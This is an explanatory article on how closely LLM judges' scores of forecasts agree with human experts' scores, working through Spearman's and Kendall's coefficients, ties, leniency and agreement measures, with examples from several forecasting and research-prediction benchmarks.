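# How well LLM judges agree with human experts on the quality of forecasts, and what moderate agreement can support

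## What is compared when an LLM judge and experts score the same forecasts?

A forecast is a claim about something that has not happened yet, often with a probability attached. People have traditionally graded forecasts by waiting for the outcome. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write far more forecasts than people ever did, and researchers have begun to use other LLMs to grade them. An LLM judge receives an output and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria describing what earns each score, and returns a score or a preference. To decide how far to trust the judge, researchers ask experts to score a sample of the same forecasts, and they report how closely the two sets of scores agree.

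That figure measures agreement between two opinions about a text and does not take into account what happened in the world. Here, forecast quality means how good a forecast or its reasoning looks under a rubric, and accuracy means how close the forecast came to the outcome.

### What forecasters produce

The simplest output is a probability, given as a percentage. In spring 2026, the online forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which AI programs ("bots") estimated the probability of events such as OpenAI filing for a stock market listing before 15 March.

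Many bots also write a rationale, the reasoning that accompanies a forecast. Metaculus prompts its own bots to note the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes, then to write the rationale and finally give the probability. For their Prophet Arena benchmark, described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models for a probability and a three-sentence rationale on events from a live prediction market. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch published the reasoning of three AI forecasting companies alongside the probabilities of human experts.

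A free-text prediction describes in words what will happen, for instance "the coalition will lose its majority over the budget and call an election in the autumn". Part of a prediction like this can come true while the rest fails.

Predictions of research results are even harder to score. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test built from 4,760 real scientific advances. In one task, the model has to propose a method that could solve a stated problem by a given date. One problem was how to separate pain relief from side effects in drugs that act on the mu opioid receptor, the target of morphine. GPT-5.4 proposed fitting a statistical model of the receptor to biosensor data and using it to search for better compounds. The advance that scientists reported was a pair of compounds that promote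 the release of GTP, a signalling molecule, more than its binding. A person or a model has to judge how much credit GPT-5.4's answer deserves.

### Scoring by outcome

For probabilities the standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. On a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

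Yang and colleagues illustrate what the Brier score rewards with an event whose true probability is 0.6. Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. They are equally good if judged only by which side of 50% they chose, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40 (lower is better), because the score penalizes Bob heavily in the 40% of cases where the event doesn't happen. When the event does happen, Bob scores 0 and Alice scores 0.16. Bob, the worse forecaster, therefore gets the better score on 60% of such questions, so only an average over many questions reliably shows the difference.

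Outcome scoring therefore needs numerical forecasts on many questions that resolve. A free-text forecast may give no probability p to put into the formula, and the outcome o of a forecast about 2040 won't be known for years. Wu and colleagues include a set of "Time Capsule" questions about future events. They can't yet measure accuracy on these questions, so they use them to study how consistent and confident the models are.

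Some questions never resolve. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win at the next election would change the chances of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody learns the answer. Even if they win, nobody can observe what the market would have done if they had lost.

The Brier score also does not measure the reasoning behind a forecast. Two models can give the same probability for different reasons, and those reasons may matter a great deal to a reader who wants to act on the forecast.

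### Scoring by an LLM judge

Prophet Arena is a convenient case for seeing how a judge works, because Yang and colleagues published the whole prompt.

To give the judges enough to score, the researchers asked each forecasting model to explain its reasoning more fully than in the usual three sentences, which made almost no difference to the accuracy of the probabilities. They then wrote a rubric with five criteria: the choice of sources, the evidence drawn from them, how the forecast combines and weighs that evidence, the treatment of uncertainty, and the link from the reasoning to the final probabilities. Each criterion is scored from 1 to 5, and the rubric describes what each score means. For weighing evidence, a forecast earns a 5 only if it gives explicit numerical weights and justifies each one, while a bare list of facts earns a 1.

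The researchers gave the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the rubric, the reasoning, and one worked evaluation that a human expert had assessed, as an anchor for the scale. They set the judge's temperature to 0, which reduces random variation between runs. The judge scored the reasoning on each criterion. GPT-5 averaged 3.88 across criteria and forecasts, and Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the eleven models in that comparison, averaged 2.68.

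The five criteria assess how a forecast is argued, not whether the event happened, and they favour a particular way of arguing. A skilled forecaster who gave a good probability estimate and one plain sentence of explanation would score badly under this rubric.

Other rubrics include the outcome in the score. In CUSP, the judge scores a proposed solution out of 10, with separate marks for qualities such as feasibility and specificity, and for alignment, which is how closely the proposal matches the method scientists used. Wu and colleagues found that average feasibility ranged from 4.8 to 6.0 across six models, while the best alignment score was 3.3. The models wrote workable plans, but mostly not the ones that succeeded. An overall score that combines feasibility and alignment therefore measures both quality and accuracy. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language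 Models* (2026) keeps them separate, using one measure for how well a proposal anticipates later research and an LLM judge to rate its resources, methods and experiments from 1 to 5. What an agreement figure means depends on whether the judge was given the outcome.

An early study that used LLMs to judge forecasts had no human graders. In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 models for the probability that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, would arrive by late 2030. Their answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of 12.5%. Each model then rated all 16 forecasts, including its own, from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as the clarity of the rationale, the comparisons with earlier technologies and the choice of statistical model.

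The researchers reported an intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistently several raters score the same items, of 0.79, where 1 is perfect consistency. The raters still differed a good deal, with average scores ranging from 2.7 for the harshest to 4.8 for the most generous. The forecast with the best overall score ranked in the top three for nine raters but 15th for another. Davide and colleagues had considered a panel of futurologists and professional forecasters but chose models instead, partly to see how the models would assess one another. The 0.79 therefore measures agreement among models, and a validation study would be needed to find out whether experts would have scored the forecasts the same way.

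### Checking the judge against experts

A validation study compares the LLM judge with experts on a sample of forecasts, because experts cannot read every forecast. A random sample is best, since hand-picked forecasts may be unusually easy to tell apart. Yang and colleagues drew 170 forecasts at random. They hid from the human raters which model had written each forecast, so that a model's reputation could not raise its score, and they hid the judge's scores so that these could not influence the raters. The raters used the same five criteria and 1-to-5 scale as the judge. With different instructions, they might have disagreed with the judge only because they were answering different questions.

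The researchers then have two scores for each forecast. They can report the average gap between the scores, or the share of forecasts on which the scores differ by at most one point. Very often they report a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the judge and the experts rank the forecasts.

An invented example shows what the comparison includes and excludes. An AI forecaster is asked whether a city's new tram line will carry its first paying passengers before 1 July. It answers 70% and writes, "Test runs ended in March, the operator has finished hiring drivers, and certification usually takes about eight weeks."

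An LLM judge with a 1-to-5 rubric gives this forecast a 4. The evidence is specific and bears on the date, but the forecast doesn't mention what could go wrong. Two transport experts read the same text under the same rubric. They know that the certifying office sent back the paperwork for the region's last two lines, and they think a competent forecaster would have mentioned it. One gives a 3 and the other a 2. The line opens on 20 June, so the forecast's Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.

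| Quantity | Where it comes from | When it exists | Tram forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge score | An LLM reading the forecast under a rubric | Almost at once | 4 out of 5 |
| Expert score | People who know the subject, using the same rubric | After days or weeks | 2.5 out of 5 |
| Outcome | The event itself, turned into a Brier score | When the question resolves, if it ever does | 0.09 (lower is better) |

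If the line had opened in August, the Brier score would have been 0.49 instead of 0.09, but the ratings of 4 and 2.5 would have been the same. A validation study measures how the LLM judge's ratings relate to the experts' ratings, not how either relates to the Brier score. The link between ratings and accuracy can be very weak. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), average human ratings of rationales correlated with the accuracy of individual forecasts at just 0.07.

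A correlation between an LLM judge's scores and experts' scores can be calculated at the item level or the system level, and it is hard to interpret without knowing which was used. Suppose five models each write 100 forecasts, and the judge and the experts score all 500. At the item level, researchers compare the scores forecast by forecast, which gives 500 pairs. At the system level, they average each model's scores first and then compare the averages, which gives five pairs and shows whether the judge ranks the models as the experts do. The two correlations can differ because random errors on single forecasts largely cancel out in an average of 100, while a tendency to overrate one model's prose style does not.

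### Why machine-written forecasts outnumber their readers

AI forecasters came close to professional ones during 2026. In FutureEval, a series run by Metaculus, a team of the ten best bots competes against a team of ten professional forecasters, and a score of 0 means that the teams did equally well. According to Metaculus, the bots scored -1.25 in the spring round, up from -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). They scored -0.26 in the next round, a gap far too small to be statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

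Results elsewhere are similar, though there is some dispute about them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two. The institute noted that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison extrapolated from them. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that sports databases and climate records could answer some of the supposedly harder questions, and that nobody had examined whether the top systems were forecasting independently or repackaging market prices.

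Those objections concern how good the systems are at novel questions and do not much affect the broad picture. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people. By August he thought they were close, with AI agents taking five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition open to both. He works with one of the companies that build these agents. In November Alexander wrote that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that the open question was how far this success extended to less traditional ones. Those include the conditional and causal questions that outcomes settle poorly or not at all.

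Bots and models already produce more forecasts than experts can read. In the spring FutureEval round, 173 bots could make up to about 51,000 forecasts on 297 questions, while ten professionals made fewer than 1,000 on 99 of those questions. The summer round had 274 bots. In Prophet Arena, 23 models would write about 31,000 rationales if each answered all 1,367 events once, but human raters scored only 170 pieces of reasoning. At ten minutes each, one expert would need more than 5,000 hours to read all 31,000.

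## What do Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients say, and what do they leave out?

The rank correlation in a validation study is usually Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ. Both coefficients use only the order in which the judge and the expert rank the forecasts. If an expert gives her top forecast 22 points and the next one 19, they count as first and second, and the size of the gap doesn't affect either coefficient.

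Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ both run from −1 to 1. They equal 1 when the judge and the expert put the forecasts in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Between those values the two scales differ, so a ρ of 0.45 does not mean the same as a τ of 0.45.

### Both coefficients by hand

In this invented example, an expert and an LLM judge score six forecasts on five criteria, each from 1 to 5, so totals can range from 5 to 25.

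| Forecast | Expert's total | Judge's total | Expert's rank | Judge's rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 19 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 17 | 24 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 14 | 17 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| E | 12 | 21 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 9 | 18 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

Spearman's ρ uses the differences in rank. Write d for the difference on one forecast and n for the number of forecasts. Then

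ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/210 = 0.49. If the judge had reversed the expert's order completely, they would have added up to 70, and ρ would have been −1.

Kendall's τ uses pairs. Six forecasts make 15 pairs, and for each pair one asks whether the judge and the expert prefer the same forecast. Write S for the number of pairs they order the same way, O for the number they order oppositely, and N for the number of pairs. Then

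τ = (S − O) / N

The two disagree on the order of five pairs (A and C, B and C, B and E, D and E, D and F) and agree on the other ten, so τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. For the same twelve scores, ρ is 0.49.

### Ties

Many rubrics end in a single score from 1 to 5, and then ties are everywhere. Dividing the totals above by five and rounding gives the expert's scores for A to F as 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and the judge's as 5, 4, 5, 3, 4, 4. The expert now ties three pairs and the judge ties four. A tied pair counts towards neither S nor O, so the plain formula could never reach 1 even if the judge copied the expert exactly. The version called τ-b corrects for this by counting, for each rater, only the pairs that the rater separated:

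τ-b = (S − O) / √((N − t₁)(N − t₂))

Here t₁ is the number of pairs the expert rates as tied, and t₂ is the number the judge rates as tied. The judge and the expert order six pairs the same way and three pairs in opposite ways, so τ-b = 3/√(12 × 11) = 0.26. Without the correction for ties, the formula gives 0.20.

The usual way to handle ties in ρ is to give tied forecasts the average of the ranks they occupy (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016, *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*). The expert ties A and B for first and second place, so each gets rank 1.5. ρ is then the ordinary Pearson correlation, r, of the ranks. Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line when one set of numbers is plotted against the other. For the rounded scores, this gives a ρ of 0.32. The short formula with Σd² holds only without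 ties, and on the same ranks it gives 0.40.

Here ρ fell from 0.49 to 0.32 because the scale got coarser, although no one's opinion of any forecast changed. With six forecasts, the size of that drop is largely due to chance. Still, a study that reports a correlation on 1-to-5 scores should state which version it used.

### The share of pairs in the same order

Kendall's τ has a plain reading. Without ties, the judge and the expert order every pair either alike or oppositely. If they order a share q of the pairs alike, then τ = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, and so

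q = (1 + τ) / 2

For the untied scores above, the judge and the expert order (1 + 0.33)/2, or 67%, of the pairs the same way, which is ten pairs out of 15. Ordering each pair by coin toss would match the expert on about 50%.

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) uses this reading to explain its results to funders. Reviewing a grant application is partly like forecasting, because the reviewer has to estimate how likely the proposed work is to succeed and what success would be worth. The researchers had six fairly small open-weight models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils, then compared the scores with those of the original reviewers. Because the applications were confidential, the models had to run offline, which open-weight models can do because anyone can download them.

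The best model was Google's Gemma 3 27B, with its scores averaged over ten differently worded prompts. Its ρ with the reviewers' mean scores averaged 0.26 across four funding calls, and its τ-b ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. A funder who used the model to pick the better of two applications would therefore match the reviewers 57% to 61% of the time. Thelwall and colleagues call this a "relatively modest improvement on guessing", but say it may be comparable to existing procedures, given how often reviewers disagree. The model was also at a disadvantage because it was given only two sections of each application, while the reviewers saw all of it.

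With ties, (1 + τ-b)/2 only approximates the share of pairs that the judge orders the same way as the expert. In the rounded example, the expert ranks one item above the other in 12 pairs. The judge agrees on six of them, disagrees on three and ties three. Breaking the judge's ties at random gives an average of 7.5 matches out of 12, or 62.5%. The formula gives 63%, so the error here is negligible.

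### Converting one coefficient into the other

Most studies of LLM judges report ρ, which has no such reading. It can be converted into τ if one is willing to assume something about the scores. The usual assumption is that they are bivariate normal: each rater's scores follow a bell curve, and a plot of one against the other is an oval cloud, narrower the higher the correlation. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, give the values that the two coefficients then approach in large samples, where r is the Pearson correlation of the underlying scores:

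τ = (2/π) arcsin(r)

ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)

Solving the second equation for r and substituting the result into the first converts ρ to τ. A ρ of 0.45 gives r = 2 sin(0.45π/6) = 0.467, and then τ = 0.31. Under this assumption, de Winter and colleagues note, ρ and r never differ by more than 0.02; τ is much smaller than both over the range that matters here.

| Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
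|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 57% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.40 | 0.27 | 64% |
| 0.45 | 0.31 | 65% |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 0.57 | 0.40 | 70% |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 80% |

If a study reports a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 between its judge and experts, the judge probably orders about two in three pairs of forecasts the same way the experts do. A τ of 0.31 in one study and a ρ of 0.45 in another may reflect the same level of agreement, even though the second number is almost 50% larger.

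The conversion works fairly well on real scores. In the grant study, a ρ of 0.26 converts to a τ of 0.18, which is in the middle of the measured range. *DeepResearch Arena* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports both coefficients for two ways of having a model score research reports, each compared with the average of three human raters. The first had a ρ of 0.84 and a τ of 0.68, and the second had a ρ of 0.81 and a τ of 0.65. The formulas give τ values of 0.65 and 0.62, both slightly too low.

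The two-in-three figure is an average over easy and hard pairs. On the same assumptions, with ρ at 0.45, the judge orders two forecasts as the expert does only 54% of the time when their expert scores are a quarter of a standard deviation apart (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). When the scores are two standard deviations apart, the figure is 77%. The judge is therefore less reliable than the average suggests for picking the best of several good forecasts, because their expert scores are close together.

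### Two judges with similar coefficients

The bell-curve assumption also hides how much the pattern of disagreement can vary. Consider ten forecasts and two invented judges.

The first judge puts the expert's worst forecast first, perhaps because it reads well but makes little sense, and keeps the other nine in the expert's order. That forecast is nine ranks out and each of the others is one rank out, so the squared rank differences add up to 81 + 9 = 90 and Spearman's ρ is 0.45. But the judge orders only nine of the 45 pairs differently from the expert, so it agrees with the expert on 80% of pairs and Kendall's τ is 0.60.

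The second judge correctly separates the five better forecasts from the five worse ones but reverses the expert's order within each group. Its ρ is 0.52, slightly higher than the first judge's. Its τ is 0.11, and it agrees with the expert on 56% of pairs.

The coefficients differ because ρ squares the differences in rank, so one enormous misplacement lowers it as much as dozens of small ones, while τ counts each reversed pair once. Xu and colleagues show that in large samples 3τ − 2ρ must lie between −1 and 1. A ρ of 0.45 is therefore compatible with any τ from −0.03 to 0.63, which means that anywhere from 48% to 82% of pairs could be in the same order. Real judges are rarely as odd as the two judges here, and the table is a reasonable guide for most of them. But these two would suit different jobs. The second is better at screening out the weaker half, while the first is better at nearly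 everything else, provided that somebody reads its top choice before acting on it. A plot of each judge's ranks against the expert's would show this difference, which neither coefficient shows alone.

### Agreement in order and agreement in score

Neither ρ nor τ changes if the judge adds five points to every score, or squeezes all its scores into the top of the scale, as long as their order stays the same. The judge in the six-forecast example is lenient, averaging 20.5 points to the expert's 15.5, but subtracting five points from each of its scores would not change either coefficient.

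Other measures do reflect leniency. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the two scores. Here it is 5 points, and it falls to 3.3 when the five points of leniency are subtracted from the judge's scores. The limits of agreement are the average difference between judge and expert plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, a range that should contain about 95% of the differences. In the example they run from 2.4 points below the expert to 12.4 above, on a 20-point scale. A range that wide is a reason to hesitate before using the judge's score in place of the expert's, however high the correlation.

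Cohen's κ applies when the scores are categories, such as pass and fail:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Suppose a forecast needs at least 15 points to pass. The expert passes three of the six forecasts and the judge passes all six. They agree on half, the share expected by chance, so κ is 0. After the five-point correction, the judge passes four and agrees with the expert on five of the six, so κ rises to 0.67. ρ is 0.49 before and after the correction.

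The grant study contains an example of this. In the first call from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, reviewers' scores on a scale from 1 to 6 averaged 4.37, with a standard deviation of 0.82. Gemma's averaged 4.70, with a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets are roughly bell-shaped, a cutoff of 4 would reject about a third of applications on the reviewers' scores and fewer than one in a hundred on Gemma's. Thelwall and colleagues knew that models tend to score academic work too generously, so they reported only rank correlations, reasoning that funders mostly need a ranking and can rescale the scores afterwards. That is a fair choice for ranking applications but would be a bad one for applying a fixed pass mark.

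Absolute measures can also mislead, because they can favor a judge that doesn't distinguish between forecasts at all. A judge that gave all six forecasts 15.5 points, the expert's average, would have a mean absolute error of 3.8, lower than the lenient judge's 5. Testing whether a judge can stand in for an expert therefore requires both a rank correlation and an absolute measure.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They had 54 LLMs judge 1,994 answers from question-answering systems against reference answers, and compared the results with the scores of three human annotators, who could give 0, 0.5 or 1. Thirty-six judges passed the first test, a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average. For the second test, the researchers grouped each judge with the three annotators and calculated κ for every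 pair of raters. A judge passed if its average κ was at most one standard deviation below that of the human pairs, and 27 of the 36 did. The nine that failed had κ values between 0.71 and 0.75, compared with 0.80 between humans.

Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is not enough, giving the example of a hypothetical judge that always scores 0.3 too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a κ of only 0.45. They are right in principle, but their data support the point less well than it first appears. The nine judges that failed the κ test were also the nine with the lowest correlations among the 36, from 0.800 to 0.823, so a correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges. A three-point scale and a reference answer probably leave a judge little room to be lenient. A rubric for forecasts that has no reference answer and uses words such as "adequate" leaves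 much more, so Gemma's grant scores are likely to be a better guide to how judges behave with such a rubric.

### Where the word "moderate" comes from

Researchers often describe a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 as moderate. The label comes from rules of thumb, which people have proposed and disputed for a century. In *Procedures in employment psychology*, Bingham and Freyd (1926) quote an early set by Rugg, in which a correlation between roughly 0.4 and 0.5 was "markedly present". They reject the idea, arguing that the size of a coefficient has to be interpreted in light of the group, the thing measured and the reliability of each measurement.

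The best-known modern bands are those of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who in 1988 called correlations of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 small, medium and large. *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2016) reports that he based them mainly on a qualitative impression rather than a systematic analysis of data. Others have since proposed their own. *User's guide to correlation coefficients* (Akoglu, 2018) compares three sets of bands, from psychology, political science and medicine. RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, lists four, including Cohen's. A study of kidney stone surgery adds another in a table headed *Approach for Interpreting the Size of a Correlation Coefficient*. These bands describe a correlation of 0.45 as follows.

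| Convention | Label for 0.45 | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Funder and Ozer | Very large | RDocumentation |
| Gignac and Szodorai | Large | RDocumentation |
| Quinnipiac University, political science | Strong | Akoglu |
| Cohen | Moderate | RDocumentation |
| Evans | Moderate | RDocumentation |
| Dancey and Reidy, psychology | Moderate | Akoglu |
| Chan, medicine | Fair | Akoglu |
| Kidney stone study | Low | The study's own table |

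Research on LLM judges also uses "moderate" inconsistently. Han and colleagues apply it to anything from 0.30 to 0.59 and credit their bands to Akoglu, but all three of Akoglu's schemes differ from theirs. Thelwall and colleagues call their correlation of 0.26 moderate in one place and "relatively low" in another. A widely used scale by Landis and Koch adds to the confusion by calling κ values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, although κ doesn't measure the same thing as a correlation coefficient.

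A more serious problem than inconsistency is that most of these bands come from fields where researchers correlate two different things, such as a personality trait and success at work, and correlations are usually small. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 322 meta-analyses in social psychology in which the average correlation was 0.21. They add that only conceptually similar variables, such as intelligence test scores and school performance, correlate as highly as 0.8. A correlation of 0.45 is impressive by that standard, but it would normally be a poor result for two measurements of the same thing, which is what an LLM judge and an expert are supposed to produce when they apply the same rubric to the same text.

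A coefficient of 0.45 between a judge and an expert may still be the best anyone could get, depending on how well experts agree with each other. If two experts who scored the same forecasts agreed at 0.9, the judge's scores would fail to capture most of what the experts agree on, but if the experts agreed at only 0.45, the judge's result would be respectable.

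## What agreement have studies of forecasts found?

Only a few studies have checked an LLM judge of forecasts against people, and they used different tasks, scales and statistics, so comparing their results takes some care. The judges also had different information. In CUSP, PreScience and IdeaForecastBench, which test forecasts about science, the judge compares each forecast with research that appeared later. In Prophet Arena and a study of forecasts made from numerical data, the judge assesses the reasoning without using the outcome.

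### When the judge knows what happened

In CUSP, the judge and the human evaluators agreed only weakly. Wu and colleagues took 60 free-text answers to questions about AI research, some written by GPT-4o and the rest by GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, could search the web for the paper that reported the real advance. Two computer science PhDs and a postdoctoral researcher scored the answers using the judge's rubric. Spearman's ρ between the judge's scores and the human scores was 0.33. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the judge and the humans put about 61% of pairs of answers in the same order.

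On a scale from 0 to 10, the judge's scores differed from the human scores by 0.75 points on average. The judge was slightly lenient, scoring answers 0.26 points higher on average, and the limits of agreement ran from 1.65 points below the human score to 2.17 above it. That range is wide for this benchmark, because the average scores of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested ran only from 3.26 to 5.04. The judge's error on one answer can therefore be larger than the gap between the best model and the worst.

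The scores were also bunched together, so the mean error of 0.75 is no evidence that the judge can tell a good answer from a bad one. The limits of agreement imply that the differences between judge and human had a standard deviation of 0.97. Given the study's Pearson correlation of 0.34, each set of scores had a standard deviation of about 0.85 if the two were equally spread out. A judge that ignored the answers and always gave the average human score would then have a mean error of about 0.68, which is smaller than the real judge's. That error could be as high as 0.83 if the human scores were more spread out than the judge's. The correlation is some evidence that the judge can tell good answers from bad ones, though with 60 answers it is imprecise.

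Two features of the check may have lowered the correlation. Each evaluator scored a different 20 answers, so if one was stricter than the others, pooling their scores added noise unrelated to the judge. The answers were probably also hard to tell apart, since GPT-4o averages 3.4 on AI questions and GPT-OSS 3.9, and the sample did not include GPT-5.4, whose answers score much higher. Wu and colleagues call the agreement "practically meaningful", but add that it varies a lot from answer to answer. That seems generous for a judge that orders only 61% of pairs as a person would. But because no two evaluators scored the same answer, we can't tell how much better a second person would have done.

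It is also unclear what the judge and the evaluators agreed about. The total score is the average of four marks (alignment, feasibility, specificity and novelty), and only alignment depends on what scientists actually did. Models already scored higher on feasibility than on alignment, and newer ones have improved mostly on specificity and novelty. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, average specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2 and novelty from 2.4 to 4.9. Alignment rose only from about 2.2 to 3.3, which accounts for about 15% of the rise in the total score.

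Wu and colleagues report agreement only for the total score. A judge could have produced the same correlation of 0.33 by matching the evaluators on how detailed a proposal was while failing to recognise the real method. Anyone using CUSP's free-text scores as a measure of foresight would need the correlation for alignment alone.

*PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement on a related task. A model reads the few earlier papers that most influenced a real AI paper, then predicts that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 acts as the judge and gives the prediction a LACER score from 1 to 10 for how similar its content is to the real abstract.

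An instruction to score similarity from 1 to 10 leaves the judge to decide what a 4 means. LACER tries to settle this with worked examples, which the researchers build in three steps:

1. They take a real paper and one of the earlier papers that influenced it, picking one whose abstract shares a middling amount of wording with the real abstract. This earlier paper is the example of a score of 1.
2. They use a paraphrase of the real abstract as the example of a score of 10.
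3. GPT-5 writes invented abstracts for the scores from 2 to 9, changing one aspect at a time, such as the task or the design of the model, so that the series moves gradually from the earlier paper to the real one.

The judge is given five such series before it scores a new prediction. This provides it with examples of every point on the scale, and nobody has to write or grade them by hand.

The judge's scores match these examples more closely at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Paraphrases of the real abstract averaged 10.00, as they should. Influential earlier papers chosen at random averaged 4.31, although the examples put a typical one at 1. Papers chosen at random from the same subject category averaged 1.27. GPT-5, the best forecaster among the models without search tools, averaged 5.64, only 1.3 points more than it would have got by copying one of the influential papers it had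 just read. Its score therefore doesn't mean that its forecasts were more than halfway to the real papers.

To test the LACER score, five of the benchmark's authors ranked ten candidate abstracts for each of ten real papers by similarity to the real abstract, with ties allowed. The researchers had drawn the candidates at random from a pool of several models' predictions and influential earlier papers. They then calculated Kendall's τ-b between LACER and the annotators, and between the annotators. The two figures are 0.57 and 0.53, but the sentence that reports them doesn't make clear which is which. Ajith and colleagues say that LACER "approaches" human agreement, which suggests that the higher figure is the agreement between annotators. Either way, LACER ordered 77% to 79% of pairs as an annotator would, and its ρ would be between 0.72 and 0.77 on the bell-curve conversion.

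Automatic measures that don't use an LLM judge did worse. ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, had a τ-b of 0.27. BERTScore and ASPIRE, which compare numerical representations of the texts' meaning, had 0.40 and 0.35. The researchers also built an earlier LLM-based score, which split each abstract into parts such as its purpose and mechanism and rated the similarity of each part out of five. They dropped it because LACER agreed with the annotators significantly better. Agreement evidently depended on how the researchers set up the comparison, not only on using an LLM. The choice of LLM seems to have mattered less, since Claude Opus 4.5 ranked the forecasting models much as GPT-5 did.

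Agreement was much higher than in CUSP partly because the task was easier for both the people and the judge. The annotators saw ten attempts at the same paper side by side, whereas CUSP's evaluators had to rate proposals for different problems on one scale. The annotators also judged only similarity to a text in front of them, without weighing it against novelty or feasibility. The attempts probably varied more too, because the models that wrote them ranged from a small Llama model to OpenAI's o3-mini. The annotators had also designed the benchmark, so they may have shared an idea of similarity that outside experts would not. The study covered only ten papers, all about AI, which is a small sample of research.

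Agreement was far worse on a yes-or-no version of this comparison. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces IdeaForecastBench, in which a system reads recent papers in a field of machine learning and forecasts five research ideas. For each idea, the benchmark retrieves the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months. A judge gives each paper three scores from 0 to 3, for whether it tackles the same problem, uses the same method, and contains what was specific about the idea. The paper counts as a match if the problem and method scores add up to at least 5 and the specificity score is at least 2.

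These decisions can be so close that a person could easily decide the other way. One forecast proposed an automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, using a program that plans its tactics over several turns of conversation. Two later papers did something similar, and the judge gave both a 3 for problem and a 2 for method. It accepted the paper whose program chose among seven ready-made attacks, with a 2 for specificity, and rejected the one whose program discovered its own strategies, with a 1.

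Li and colleagues report two kinds of agreement for these decisions. One is between two LLM judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. On one set of forecasts by GPT-4.1, they gave the same verdict on 95.0% of the pairs of forecast and paper, but Cohen's κ was only 0.54 because matches are rare. GPT-4.1-mini accepted about 6% of these pairs, and two judges that each accepted 6% at random would agree on 89%. If both judges accepted about 6%, then both accepted only about four in ten of the pairs that at least one of them accepted. On forecasts by Qwen2.5-7B, where matches were more common, raw agreement was lower (89.4%) and κ was slightly higher (0.59). Some of the disagreement may come from technical failures, because the Qwen judge did not always return a usable verdict.

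The researchers measured the other kind, agreement with people, only on an earlier run of the benchmark, with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. In the first study, one expert labelled 80 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts, then read the verdicts and the reasons for them and reconsidered every disagreement. After this, the expert agreed with 36 of the judge's 40 matches, or 90%. In a second study, eight members of the research group labelled 340 pairs and never saw the judge's verdicts. They confirmed an estimated 46% of the judge's matches. The judge also found only about 4% of the pairs that they considered matches.

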